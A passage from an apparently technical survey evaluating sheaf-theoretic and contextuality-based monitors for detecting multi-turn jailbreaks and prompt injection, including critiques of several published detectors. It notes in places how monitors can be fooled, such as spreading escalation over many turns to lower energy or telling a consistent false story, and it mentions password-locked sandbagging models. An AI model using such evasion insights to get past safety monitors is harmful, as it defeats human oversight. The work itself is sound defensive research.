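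Robinson proves that the consistency radius sets a lower limit on the change needed to restore a global section. If c is the radius and no restriction map stretches distances by more than a factor of K, then reaching any global section requires changing at least one piece by c/(1 + K) or more. With identity maps K is 1, so the limit is c/2. Yokoyama describes the radius as the least change that restores a global section, which is not how Robinson defines it.

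The least change can be much larger than this limit. Suppose a conversation escalates evenly from 0 to 1 in ten steps, with midpoints on the overlaps. The radius is then 0.05 and the limit is 0.025. The nearest constant assignment in Robinson's measure is 0.5 everywhere, which changes the first and last turns by 0.5, or 20 times the limit. Slowing the escalation reduces the radius further, but the least change stays at 0.5. A detector based on the radius therefore has the same weakness as one based on the energy of a chain. Computing the least change itself would avoid this weakness.

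### H1 and the conversation

H1 is the space of edge data that no assignment to the nodes can produce. Formally, it is the quotient C1/im δ, where C1 is the space of all possible edge data and im δ, the image of δ, is the part that δ can produce. Anwer, Riess and Hale (2026) explain in *Multi-Agent System Identification with Nonlinear Sheaf Diffusion* that any edge data splits into a part inside the image and a part perpendicular to it, and that the perpendicular parts form a copy of H1.

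H1 depends only on the graph and the restriction maps, not on what anyone said, so a nonzero H1 does not prove a contradiction. If a monitor computes disagreements from the turns' own vectors, the result is δx, which lies in the image of δ by definition. Its component in H1 is therefore zero for every conversation, including harmful ones.

With identity maps, the dimension of H1 is the number of independent loops in the graph times the length of the embedding vectors. Comparing all pairs of turns in a nine-turn conversation creates 28 independent loops, so with embeddings of 768 numbers, H1 has dimension 28 × 768 = 21,504. The dimension would be the same if all nine messages were identical.

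*Foundations of Algebraic Architecture Theory* (2026) states explicitly that the size of the space gives the number of independent discrepancies it could record, and that a separate calculation is needed to tell whether the actual data contain one. *Sheaves are the canonical datastructure for sensor integration* (2016) similarly gives a camera example in which H1 has dimension 1, and concludes only that inconsistent data can exist.

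*Capability Sheaves for Compositional Agent-Harness Repair* (2026) tested a sheaf on a real software repository. The edge data had 233 dimensions, and assignments to the nodes could produce 173 of them, which left 60 for H1. The paper says these dimensions "describe the representation, not failure prevalence". To find failures, it used a related construction that treats the node data as fixed. In that experiment, the result amounted to a list of the edges whose two ends disagreed, which a direct comparison would also give.

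H1 can also describe what observations leave undetermined, even when there is no contradiction. Anwer and colleagues studied how to infer the forces between agents, such as robots, from their movements. Some patterns of force along the edges cancel at every node and leave the movements unchanged, and these patterns form a copy of H1. On a cycle with a nonzero H1, a false law of interaction produced exactly the same movements as the true one, so no one could tell from the movements which law was at work. When the researchers changed the maps so that H1 was zero, the two laws produced different movements.

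### Differences that cannot all hold

H1 becomes relevant when the edge data come from a separate source. Suppose a judge model sees three turns two at a time and reports how much more severe one is than the other. It says that turn 2 is one grade above turn 1, turn 3 is one grade above turn 2, and turn 1 is one grade above turn 3. These reports require three differences:

x₂ − x₁ = 1, x₃ − x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₃ = 1

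The left-hand sides always add up to 0, because each grade appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right-hand sides add up to 3. So no grades satisfy all three equations, which means the required differences lie outside the image of δ.

The least squared error measures how far the required differences, 1, 1 and 1, are from any that three grades can produce. The differences between three grades, taken in a cycle, always add up to 0, and the closest such differences to 1, 1 and 1 are 0, 0 and 0. Each misses its requirement by 1, so the least squared error is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

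If the third report instead put turn 1 two grades below turn 3, the required differences would be 1, 1 and −2. The grades 0, 1 and 2 satisfy them exactly, so the error is 0. The graph and the maps are the same in both cases, so H1 has dimension 1 in both. To tell the cases apart, we have to check whether the required differences lie in the image.

The second set of reports describes a clear, steady escalation. Its loop error is zero because the judge measured the escalation correctly. The escalation shows in the fitted grades, which rise from 0 to 2, so a detector that used only the error would miss it.

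*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) uses the same calculation to rank items from pairwise comparisons. It finds the scores whose differences best fit the comparisons and uses the remaining error to assess how reliable the ranking is. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) divides comparisons into a consistent part, a locally inconsistent part and a globally inconsistent part. Local inconsistency appears around triangles, as in the judge's first set of reports, and global inconsistency appears only around longer loops.

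According to the 2008 paper, some cyclic inconsistency is normal in real ranking data. An error around a loop means that the judge's reports cannot all be right, but the judge, rather than the user, may have caused it.

Spreading a change over more turns lowers the squared error around a loop, just as it lowers a chain's energy. If the required differences around a loop of m edges add up to S, the smallest possible squared error is S²/m. Suppose a judge finds no difference between neighbouring drafts in a nine-draft conversation, but puts the last draft one grade above the first. The loop has nine edges and S is 1, so the error is 1/9, compared with 1/3 for a loop of three drafts. S is 1 in both cases, so it is a better measure to monitor than the squared error.

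*Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026) looks for a similar failure inside language models. It uses a graph whose nodes hold a model's internal states and whose edges join paraphrases. If the edge data computed from the model do not sum to zero around some cycle, the model is not processing the paraphrases equivalently. Here too, the evidence is a particular set of edge data, and the size of H1 alone would not reveal the failure.

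### When H1 vanishes on trees

On a tree with identity maps, we can choose node values that meet any required differences along the edges. A program can give the first node any value, add the required difference to get the next node's value, and continue outwards. No edge leads back to a node that already has a value, so H1 is zero. A chain of turns is a tree of this kind, much as sliding windows form an acyclic cover.

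With other maps, the shape of the graph does not by itself determine whether H1 is zero. *Foundations of Algebraic Architecture Theory* requires every restriction map to be surjective, meaning that it can produce every value in the edge's space. The same step-by-step method then works, because we can always choose a value at each new node that produces the required value on its edge. But if a graph has only two nodes joined by one edge, and both maps send everything to zero, no assignment can produce a nonzero difference on that edge, so H1 is nonzero.

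Wang and Wu (2026) give a less extreme warning in *PAGR*. Two outer nodes are each joined to a third, and all three hold vectors in a plane. Each outer node's map flattens the plane onto a line, while the third node's maps are identities. If the two lines point in the same direction, H1 has dimension 1, and the edges can restrict the third node's value to two separate parallel lines, so no value satisfies both. If the lines point in different directions, they always cross, and H1 is zero.

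Wang and Wu also prove a result that applies well to conversations. If a detector predicts each turn from exactly one earlier turn and records the prediction error on the edge between them, H1 is zero whatever linear maps it uses. Any pattern of errors is then possible, so no pattern can count as a contradiction.

### Why PAGR relies on H0

PAGR is a proposed framework for choosing which stored facts to show a language model. It places facts about related things in a graph and uses a matrix for each kind of relation. Its main structural diagnostic is the dimension of H0, which shows whether any nonzero assignment of values to the nodes is consistent with all the matrices. Assigning zero to every node is always consistent, so it doesn't count.

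Wang and Wu explain the choice with a triangle whose nodes and edges all carry three-dimensional vectors. When the matrices are compatible, H0 and H1 both have dimension 3. For typical conflicting matrices, both have dimension 0. In this example, H1 is therefore nonzero when consistent assignments exist, although a reader might expect a nonzero H1 to indicate conflict.

The example of three agents recording a beam's length shows the same reversal with single numbers. With their faulty conversion, a trip around the loop multiplies every length by 1.016. Only a length of zero comes back unchanged, so H0 has dimension 0. With the correct factor, every length comes back unchanged, so H0 has dimension 1. The graph has as many nodes as edges, so H1 has the same dimension as H0, which is 0 for the faulty conversion and 1 for the correct one.

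Dong and colleagues give the general rule for the case where every node and edge has vectors of the same length r. The dimension of H0 minus the dimension of H1 equals r × (number of nodes − number of edges). If a connected graph has more edges than nodes, H1 must be nonzero whatever the maps are, and Wang and Wu call it vacuous as a diagnostic in that case.

H0 is a better test of the maps, but it doesn't depend on the data either. With identity maps on a connected graph, its dimension is always the length of one vector. It can vary with what was said only if a program derives the maps from the text. Wang and Wu therefore recommend reporting the energy as well. If the energy is positive and H0 is nonzero, the present data disagree, but consistent data are possible. If H0 is zero, the maps conflict and no nonzero data can satisfy them. Wang and Wu add that "consistency is not truth", since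 low energy shows only that the data agree under the chosen maps.

### Comparing unlike data

With maps other than identities, the Laplacian can compare records in different formats. Suppose a user claims to own a server, and an official record lists its owner. The user's turn holds three numbers, for claimed ownership, politeness and urgency, such as (1, 0.9, 0.7). The official record holds two, for whether the user is the owner and the server's age in years, such as (0, 3).

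Subtracting these vectors makes no sense, but a designer can give the edge a single number for ownership. The restriction maps (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0) pick out that number from each side, giving 1 and 0, so the edge contributes an energy of 1. Politeness, urgency and age have no effect because the maps discard them. Hansen and Ghrist likewise discard subjects that two people never discuss.

They also suggest using restriction maps to model people who lie about their opinions, perhaps only to certain others and on certain subjects. A map can then send a private opinion to a different public statement. Zero energy means the public statements match, even if the private opinions differ. A manipulator who tells everyone the same false story would create no disagreement unless an edge connects someone to an independent record.

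The energy also depends on the scale of the maps. Multiplying both maps on the ownership edge by 10 raises that edge's energy from 1 to 100, even though the conversation hasn't changed. Hansen and Ghrist interpret such scaling as the emphasis placed on disagreement along that edge. Yokoyama recommends dividing the energy by the squared size of the data so that rescaling the data has no effect, but the result still depends on how the designer weights different features. An energy threshold is therefore meaningful only while these choices stay fixed.

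### Locating the disagreement

The energy is a sum over edges, so a monitor can report which comparison contributes most. In the speech example, the edge between drafts 2 and 3 contributes 0.64 of the total 0.68, or 94%. Robinson's method similarly calculates the consistency radius on parts of the data. With midpoints on the overlaps, drafts 1 and 2 form a consistent group at a tolerance of 0.1, and draft 3 joins them only at 0.4. Robinson proves that small changes in the data or the maps cause only small changes in these results, which is useful when the data are noisy.

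The monitor has to keep the separate disagreements in δx to find the edge, because the Laplacian alone doesn't determine them. Hansen and Ghrist show this with two different sheaves on two nodes that have the same Laplacian, with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The first sheaf has three edges and the energy (x₁ − x₂)² + x₁² + x₂². The second has one edge and the energy ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ³⁄₂(x₁ − x₂)². The two energies are equal for every x₁ and x₂, but they come from different comparisons.

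The terms x₁² and x₂² in the first sheaf come from edges that have a zero map at one end. Such an edge adds a penalty that depends only on the value at the node on its other end. A designer could use one to penalize harmful content directly, but its contribution would be the square of an ordinary per-turn score.

Locating the disagreement works best when the change is sudden. In an even escalation, every edge between neighbouring turns contributes the same D²/n², so no edge stands out. The same problem arises with the judge's three incompatible reports, where the best fit leaves an error of 1 on each edge and there is no reason to blame one report more than another.

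## Turning text into a sheaf, and what the tests show

The sheaf Laplacian needs vectors and restriction maps, but a conversation is only text. A designer first has to decide what each turn's vector records, which turns to compare and what counts as a match. The mathematics doesn't settle these choices. *Sheaf theory* (2025), a survey of sheaves in machine learning, points out that a sheaf doesn't even determine its Laplacian, and calls the remaining choice "a modeling problem".

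The bulk-mail operator in the Cisco Talos logs described the same address lists both as the operator's own former users and as third-party audiences. A detector could record the source of each list in a fixed form, ask a language model how well the two statements fit together, or compute an embedding of each statement, and each method discards different information.

### Typed claims

A typed claim is an entry in a fixed form, such as "source of the address list: own users". If we code own users as 1 and third parties as 0, the operator's two statements become 1 and 0, and an edge with identity maps gives them an energy of 1. *Spectral Sheaf Heuristics for Consistency Detection in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bayat, 2026) describes how to write restriction maps by hand for such records. Identity maps suit two records that should be equal. A known transformation, such as a rotation, suits two robots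 that use different coordinates, and a projection suits two records when one holds more than the other.

A form captures only what its designer expected. If the form had no field for the source of an address list, it would record no disagreement between the operator's statements. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, mention an earlier attempt to encode sentences algebraically, such as conflicting quantities in medical advice, and call that kind of encoding "somewhat brittle".

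A program also has to fill in the form from free text, and its mistakes can look just like contradictions. If it gets 2% of entries wrong and the errors are independent, a conversation with 20 entries has a 33% chance of containing at least one error.

*Sheaf-Guarded Updates*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows how much depends on this reading step. It models an agent's stored knowledge as a cellular sheaf and checks each change for contradictions before the agent accepts it. The first test used proof dependencies, which record the results a proof relies on. With an exact representation, checking the disagreement on each edge separated coherent from incoherent cases perfectly (F1 of 1). With 14% relative noise, F1 was at least 0.94.

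Another test used 507 definitions and theorems from mathlib, a library of mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean, along with 954 dependencies that Lean had certified. The undamaged data showed no disagreement beyond rounding error, and the check caught all 62 errors the researchers introduced.

The results were much worse when the input was ordinary language. In a study of 990 lemmas from ten areas of mathematics, with live proposals from a language model, a coarse reading of the wording gave valid and contradictory items overlapping scores, so no threshold could separate them. The paper calls this "structural aliasing", and it resembles Heng's observation aliasing. The paper identifies the accuracy of the loader, the program that turns text into sheaf data, as the main constraint. Once the loader has given two different statements the same data, no later calculation can tell them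 apart.

A conversation that conceals its purpose is likely to be harder to load than mathematical statements, which are unusually precise. A finer loader might do better on the lemmas, since the overlap came from coarse loading, according to the study. But that loader could translate the lemmas into an exact formal language, and no comparable language exists for what a user intends.

The perfect F1 is also weak evidence for gluing, because it came from testing edges one at a time. Each test compares two neighbouring records, which a conventional database check could also do.

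### Two systems that misread H1

Even with a perfect loader, a detector can fail if its designer chose the wrong score. Bayat proposes the Phronesis Index, which estimates consistency from the eigenvalues of the Laplacian and is supposed to drop when a contradiction appears. It was tested on a maze, a learning agent that had to avoid hazards, a team of robots, and networks of up to 50,000 agents, but not on text. Computing the index takes roughly N log N steps for N agents, compared with N³ for an exact calculation of H1.

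The index is fast, but it rests on a false theorem. Bayat states that the dimension of H1 is the number of zero eigenvalues of the Laplacian minus one, reasoning that these eigenvalues count both H0 and H1. They count only H0, because Lx is zero exactly when x has zero energy. *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* (Grover and Bourgerie, 2026) gives the correct rule. A triangle with one number at each node and identity maps is a counterexample. Its Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue, so Bayat's formula gives 0, but H1 has dimension 1 because the triangle contains a loop.

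In Bayat's example, three robots, each linked to the other two, estimate a target's position as (2, 3), (7, 8) and (5, 5). H1 has dimension 2, because there is one loop and two coordinates, and it would still have dimension 2 if the robots agreed. Bayat gives the dimension as 1 and wrongly attributes it to the contradiction. The energy does distinguish the two cases, since it is 50 + 13 + 13 = 76 for these estimates and 0 if the robots agree. Comparing any two robots' estimates would also reveal the disagreement.

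In the maze, Bayat introduces a contradiction by reversing the direction the agent believes it is facing in one cell. This changes the data on a node but not the graph or the maps, so the eigenvalues of the Laplacian, and any index computed from them, stay the same. Bayat reports that using the index as an extra reward reduced the learning agent's safety violations. If so, the index helped for some reason other than measuring H1.

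A forum post, *using sheaf cohomology for structural contradiction*, presents a similar system, SIGMA, and treats a nonzero H1 as proof that an AI system's knowledge cannot be made consistent. Its example has four nodes in a cycle, each holding two numbers. Three edges require their ends to be equal, and the fourth flips the sign of the second number. The post concludes that no assignment satisfies all four edges.

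But putting (1, 0) on every node satisfies them, since the flip only forces the second number to be zero. The flip reduces the dimension of H0 from 2 to 1, because without it any pair of numbers would work. H1 has the same dimension as H0, because the nodes hold eight numbers in total and so do the edges. Adding the conflicting map therefore lowers the dimension of H1 from 2 to 1, and a monitor that checked for a rise in H1 would miss the conflict.

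The example can still represent a real contradiction. If the second number must be 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no", the four edges form a Liar cycle, and neither value works. The vector space also allows 0, which does work and could stand for "no claim". A vector encoding can thus make incompatible claims look consistent by allowing a solution in which no claim is made.

### Consistency ratings from a language model

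Asking a language model how well two statements fit together removes the need to design a form for every subject. Huntsman and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each model to explain the logical relationship between two claims and then rate their consistency from 0 to 10. They repeated the question 100 times for each pair. When they ran the whole experiment again, the ratings had almost the same distribution.

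GPT-3.5's ratings sometimes fell into two groups. For example, it sometimes rated the pair "The theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "The earth is flat" 0. Its explanation was that the first claim respects scientific evidence and the second goes against it, although neither claim rules out the other. The researchers found no such errors in the GPT-4 explanations they spot-checked. Both models are now long out of date, so their error rates matter less than whether ratings of pairs contain the right information.

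A harder example in the same study suggests that they may not. It uses three claims:

- The earth is flat.
- The earth has a blue sky.
- Flat planets have red skies.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. The models sometimes gave the first and third claims a lower rating as a pair, and Huntsman and colleagues conclude that the hidden inconsistency is detectable. But those two claims don't conflict, since a flat earth with a red sky would satisfy both. A perfect rater would give all three pairs a 10, so the contradiction would not show up in the ratings.

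Replacing the ratings with tables of allowed combinations wouldn't help. For each pair of claims, all four combinations of true and false are possible, and the only impossible case is all three claims being true. A detector has to give the rater all three claims at once, which is what a hub does.

A consistency rating of 6 also has no sign to give it a direction, unlike a judge's report that one turn is a grade more severe than another. Adding ratings around a loop therefore doesn't test anything. Ratings don't supply node vectors or restriction maps either.

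Huntsman and colleagues only outline how to get from local ratings to a global verdict. They suggest treating claims as a satisfiability problem, in which each clause restricts a few true-or-false variables and a global section is an assignment that satisfies every clause. They didn't run this step on text. They also warn that the order in which claims arrive may affect the result, and know of no fully consistent way to handle that. This is a serious problem for conversations, where facts can change. A user who has no access to a server at turn 2 may have it by turn 9, and a detector that ignores time would flag this as a contradiction.

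### Embeddings and learned maps

A program can compute an embedding for any turn without a form or a rater. But the distance between embeddings mostly reflects differences in subject and wording. The mail operator's two accounts of the address lists share a subject, so their embeddings may be close together even though the accounts conflict. A harmless change of subject can produce a much larger distance.

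Restriction maps could in principle pick out the features that matter. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, by Grant and Wang, tests this idea on the internal states of five language models with 124 million to 13 billion parameters. They took 200 pairs of paraphrases, recorded a model's state for each sentence about two-thirds of the way through its layers, and joined each sentence to its paraphrase with an edge. They used principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which data vary most, to find a single matrix that reduced each state to 128 numbers.

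Both ends of every edge used this matrix, so the energy is just the squared distance between the reduced states. The Laplacian that Grant and Wang analyse describes how those states vary within pairs. They acknowledge this, and explain that although they label the directions with the most disagreement "H1", the true H1 is zero because separate pairs contain no loops.

Removing the "H1" directions changed the models' output 3.5 to 26.5 times as much as removing random directions with the same total variance. Twenty of the most stable directions, labelled "H0", were enough to identify the right fact among 200 in 60% to 68% of cases, compared with 0.5% for guessing. But random directions also did fairly well, and on Mistral-7B they slightly outperformed the stable ones, by 69.8% to 68%.

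The experiment closest to a detection test used the energy to separate paraphrases from randomly paired sentences, with an AUROC of at least 0.88 on every model. Manipulation is harder to detect because neighbouring turns in a gradual escalation stay on the same subject, so they look more like paraphrases than like random pairs.

The choice of map made a large difference. In one experiment, Grant and Wang altered Llama-2-7B's internal states to change the style of its answers and counted how often the answers kept the right fact. When they used the map from principal component analysis and steered along the "H1" directions, the answers kept the right fact in 12.1% of cases. The best result with a map trained to contrast the two sides was 31%.

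A designer could also let a neural network compute a separate map for each end of each edge. *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks* (Fiorini, Coppola and Liò, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the network computes these maps from the data at both ends. This flexibility creates two problems. First, if training only rewards low energy on harmless conversations, the network can map everything to zero, which gives every attack zero energy too. Training therefore also needs examples that should disagree. Second, because the maps depend on both turns, the disagreement on an edge can be almost any function of those turns, so the detector is a classifier of pairs of turns whose scores are added up over a graph.

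### Does the sheaf do the work?

Sheaf neural networks pass data between the nodes of a graph through restriction maps. Researchers have compared them with simpler versions, and the results show whether learned maps improve on identity maps. The tests are mostly classification tasks, so they don't measure how well sheaves detect contradictions.

*On the Necessity of Learnable Sheaf Laplacians* (Hernandez Caralt, Gonzalez i Catala and colleagues, 2026) fixed every map to the identity and tested the resulting model on five standard benchmarks in which neighbouring nodes often belong to different classes. Learned maps should be most useful in such cases. The table gives the percentage of nodes each version classified correctly.

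| Maps | Texas | Wisconsin | Squirrel | Chameleon | Cornell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 88.01 | 88.82 | 53.27 | 67.35 | 85.95 |
| Learned, original design | 85.95 | 89.41 | 56.34 | 68.68 | 86.49 |

The study compares the identity version with eight sheaf designs, giving 36 results. In 30 of them, the difference is no larger than one standard deviation. In the other six, the identity version does better five times and worse once, on Squirrel in the table above. On Squirrel and Chameleon, it used a setting that departs slightly from pure identity maps, but it still learned no maps.

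Hernandez Caralt and colleagues suggest that these benchmarks are easy for a plain network because each class has a distinctive mix of neighbours. A harder benchmark might therefore favour learned maps. *Sheaf Neural Networks with Connection Laplacians* (2022) had already found that maps computed before training matched or beat learned ones on most datasets. They also consistently beat random maps, so bad maps can do harm. But the identity version later outperformed the precomputed maps on Squirrel and Chameleon.

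The study also measured how much neighbouring nodes disagreed inside the trained networks. According to the theory behind sheaf networks, disagreement under the learned maps should shrink towards zero from layer to layer, while the plain differences between neighbours remain. Instead, disagreement was generally higher under the learned maps than under identity maps. A designer therefore can't assume that maps trained for some other task will give consistent data a low energy.

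Fiorini and colleagues ran 1,890 experiments on 14 datasets, testing networks on graphs, or parts of graphs, that they had not seen in training. A conversation monitor must do the same, because every new conversation is a new graph. The type of restriction map mattered more than any other sheaf-specific choice, and unrestricted matrices worked best. But standard components such as normalization and dropout explained more of the variation in performance than all the sheaf choices together, and the sheaf networks did not perform as well as the best ordinary networks. *Sheaf-MPNN* concludes from this benchmark and the identity comparison that the value of a learned sheaf depends strongly on the task.

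A sheaf should have its clearest advantage on loops, which Grover and Bourgerie tested directly. Holonomy is the combined effect of the maps on a vector that travels once around a loop. For the faulty beam conversion, it is multiplication by 1.016. In their networks, the maps rotate vectors in a plane, so the holonomy is an angle. Unless that angle is zero, only the zero vector is consistent all the way around.

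The networks were trained to count triangles in graphs, a task in which information about loops should help. The average holonomy around a triangle was about 1 degree after training on 30 graphs and about 45 degrees after training on 3,000, which shows that the networks had learned maps that conflict around loops.

To find out whether the networks used these maps, Grover and Bourgerie replaced the maps without retraining the networks. In networks trained on 1,000 graphs, the mean squared error rose by 1.53 with maps without holonomy, 1.67 with the learned maps shuffled among the edges, and 1.96 with identity maps. These are large increases, since always guessing the average count would give an error of about 1.

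Yet networks that had identity maps from the start could do better than those with learned maps. After training on 3,000 graphs their error was 0.18, while a simple regression on the number of links at each node had an error of 0.05 after training on only 30. More holonomy didn't go with better counting either, and on graphs where every node has six neighbours, the networks developed holonomy without learning to count.

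A sheaf detector for conversations could likewise fail when someone removes its learned maps, even if a detector trained without them would work just as well. Testing this requires training a second version with identity maps on the same conversations.

### Topology without gluing

Several safety methods use topology or graph Laplacians but don't test whether local pieces fit into a whole, so their successes are not evidence for the sheaf proposal, even when they use similar terms.

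Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points. A program joins points that lie within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. These loops are holes in the cloud, unrelated to loops of comparisons that cannot all be true.

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied persistent homology to the internal states of six language models. Some prompts included a retrieved text with hidden instructions, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The states from these prompts had fewer loops, which formed at larger distances and lasted longer. A classifier that used at most 41 summary numbers for each cloud of states perfectly separated the prompts with hidden instructions from those without.

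However, the classifier worked on whole clouds of 4,096 states from different prompts, and a single conversation doesn't provide nearly enough points for that. On Mistral 7B, an ordinary linear classifier that classified one prompt at a time was at least 99.5% accurate at every layer compared. Fay and colleagues think their method is mainly useful for explaining how the attack changes a model's internal states. They tested it on prompt injection and on models trained to underperform until they receive a password, but not on multi-turn jailbreaks.

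*Spectral Guardrails* also looks for prompt injection inside the model. It builds a graph from attention, the weights a model uses to relate each piece of text to the others, and measures the graph's algebraic connectivity. This value, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, is zero if the graph splits into separate parts. The paper argues that a successful injection must make the connectivity collapse.

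On seven models, the method reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.99. On the benchmark where wording provided the fewest clues, it scored 0.965, compared with 0.951 for a simple detector based on word frequencies. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) uses the structure of attention to look for hallucinations when agents use tools.

Low connectivity means that parts of the text have little attention between them, not that they contradict each other. Two contradictory statements could have strong attention between them. The reported tests are on prompt injection, so they don't show what happens in a gradual attack. Crescendo refers back to the model's own replies at every step, which might keep the attention graph well connected.

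HoloAegis is the only method in this section with a published test on multi-turn attacks. In *HoloAegis*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the method "topological inference", but it works by measuring the distance from a text's embedding to the centres of clusters of known safe and unsafe texts. They compared its performance with that of two ordinary guard models, which are language models trained to recognize harmful content. The table gives the AUROC on three sets of single prompts.

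| Test | HoloAegis | ShieldGemma-2B | WildGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages (ToxicChat) | 0.962 | 0.862 | 0.963 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.987 | 0.340 | 0.789 |
| Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes (XSTest) | 0.625 | 0.798 | 0.982 |

HoloAegis did well when harmful requests formed tight clusters and badly when the verdict depended on context. This suggests it may struggle to detect multi-turn attacks, where context matters most.

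For conversations, HoloAegis keeps two moving averages of the embeddings, one that reacts quickly to new turns and one that reacts slowly. A large gap between them suggests the conversation has moved away from its earlier content. The test used 496 conversations, and a simple classifier turned each method's measurements into a score.

| Method | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn only | 0.656 | 0.562–0.737 |
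| Window of three turns | 0.636 | 0.545–0.732 |
| One moving average | 0.684 | 0.605–0.775 |
| Gap between fast and slow averages | 0.730 | 0.647–0.810 |

The two averages did best, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance, and Li and colleagues call the result only "a promising signal". The three-turn window did no better than the last turn alone, and longer windows also failed to help GradSafe on real chats. HoloAegis can also compute a Dirichlet energy on a graph of policy rules, but only for auditing. The multi-turn test used moving averages, which measure drift and involve no gluing.

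## Contextuality measures and what they need from a conversation

Contextuality theory needs only a set of questions and a record of how often each answer comes up. This avoids some of the choices that make a sheaf detector hard to build, such as the choice of embeddings and restriction maps. The theory comes from quantum physics, but its definitions apply to any tables of statistics, including tables of a language model's answers.

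### Questions asked in overlapping sets

*On Contextuality as a Feature of Logic and Probability Theory* (2026) explains contextuality with a game. In each round, Alice and Bob each choose one of two envelopes and find a 0 or a 1 inside. After many rounds, they compare notes and work out how often each pair of numbers came up for each of the four combinations of envelopes.

Suppose all four envelopes held their numbers before anyone opened them, and the players chose which to open independently of the contents. Each round would then have a complete list of four numbers, of which the players saw two, and a single joint distribution over these lists would reproduce all four tables. If no joint distribution can reproduce them, the tables are contextual.

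A monitor could build similar tables by asking a judge model four yes-or-no questions about a transcript, two at a time: A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. Each pair is a context, a set of questions asked together. The model's answers vary from run to run, so the monitor would ask each pair many times and record how often each combination of answers occurs.

Abramsky, Barbosa and Mansfield (2017), in *The Contextual Fraction as a Measure of Contextuality*, call such a collection of tables an empirical model and require the tables to agree on their overlaps, so the share of "yes" answers to B must be the same whether B appears with A or with C. Contextuality is then a gluing failure for probability distributions, and by Vorob'ev's theorem it can occur only if the contexts form a cycle.

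### The contextual fraction

The contextual fraction, the share of the statistics that no joint distribution can explain, comes from a linear program. This is a standard type of problem in which a computer maximizes a sum subject to linear limits. With four yes-or-no questions there are 16 complete lists of answers, and the program works as follows:

1. Give each list a weight of zero or more.
2. For every pair of answers in every table, add up the weights of the lists that contain that pair. The total must not exceed the pair's observed probability.
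3. Make the sum of all the weights as large as possible.

The largest possible sum of the weights is the share of the data that complete lists can explain, and the contextual fraction is 1 minus that share. The program maximizes the sum of the entries of b, subject to Mb ≤ v and b ≥ 0, where b holds the weights, v holds the observed probabilities, and M is a matrix of zeros and ones that records which list contains which pair.

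Suppose each question gets "yes" half the time in every context. The two answers agree with probability p in three contexts and with probability 1 − p in the fourth. For p = 0.85, the tables are:

| Context | yes, yes | yes, no | no, yes | no, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.425 |
| B and C | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.425 |
| C and D | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.425 |
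| D and A | 0.075 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.075 |

The usual pattern is "agree" in the first three contexts and "disagree" in the last. This is a Liar cycle, so every complete list of answers breaks the pattern in at least one context. The observed answers break it 15% of the time in each context, for a total of 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. Each list's weight counts toward this total at least once, so the lists can explain at most 0.6 of the data. They reach 0.6 when the eight lists that break the pattern only once each have a weight of 0.075, which doesn't exceed any limit. The contextual fraction is therefore 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

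Physicists usually work with a number called S, which is the sum of the correlations in the first three contexts minus the correlation in the fourth. The correlation in a context is the probability that the two answers agree minus the probability that they differ, so S = 4(2p − 1). A complete list follows the pattern in at most three contexts, so its S is at most 3 − 1 = 2, and the same limit applies to any mixture of lists. S can be at most 4 in general.

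Abramsky and colleagues prove that the contextual fraction equals the largest violation of any limit of this kind, rescaled so that the greatest possible violation is 1. In this example, the fraction is (S − 2)/2, or zero if S is below 2.

| p | S | Contextual fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |

A very simple program can reach the maximum contextual fraction of 1. It flips a coin for the first answer and repeats that answer for the second question, except for the pair D and A, where it gives the opposite answer. Each question still gets "yes" half the time. The program can do this because it receives both questions together, as does a language model that reads them in one prompt. A high contextual fraction therefore shows that the answers depend on the pair, but not that the transcript contains a contradiction.

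### When one question changes the answer to another

Conversations violate the requirement that tables agree on their overlaps, because earlier turns change later answers. In contextuality theory this is signalling.

Multi-turn attacks rely on the answer to a question changing with its context. If the question is "does the model comply?" and the contexts are an outright request and a gradual approach, the share of "yes" answers for GPT-4o shifted by 59 percentage points between contexts in experiments by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues.

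The ordinary contextual fraction gives misleading results for such data. The part of the data that a joint distribution explains cannot contain any signalling, so every table with signalling gets a contextual fraction above zero. Vallée, Emeriau and colleagues (2023), in *Corrected Bell and Noncontextuality Inequalities for Realistic Experiments*, therefore introduced a signalling fraction. It is the smallest share of the statistics that no set of tables without signalling can explain, and a similar linear program computes it. The corrected criterion for contextuality is:

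contextual fraction > 2|M| × signalling fraction

Here |M| is the number of contexts. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024) explain in *Developments in Sheaf-Theoretic Models of Natural Language Ambiguities* that the factor includes |M| because signalling can disturb each context independently and the effects can add up. The 2 comes from how the proof measures the distance between two distributions.

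With four contexts, data meet the criterion only if the contextual fraction is more than eight times the signalling fraction. The contextual fraction can't exceed 1, so no data can meet the criterion once the signalling fraction reaches 1/8.

The signalling fraction is at least as large as the biggest shift between contexts in any question's share of "yes" answers. Suppose B gets "yes" 60% of the time when asked with A and 40% of the time when asked with C. An explanation without signalling can cover at most 40% "yes", the lower of the two "yes" rates, and 40% "no", the lower of the two "no" rates. That leaves at least 20% unexplained. With four contexts, a shift of 12.5 points in one question therefore rules out a positive result. If the contextual fraction is 0.4, a shift of 5 points is enough.

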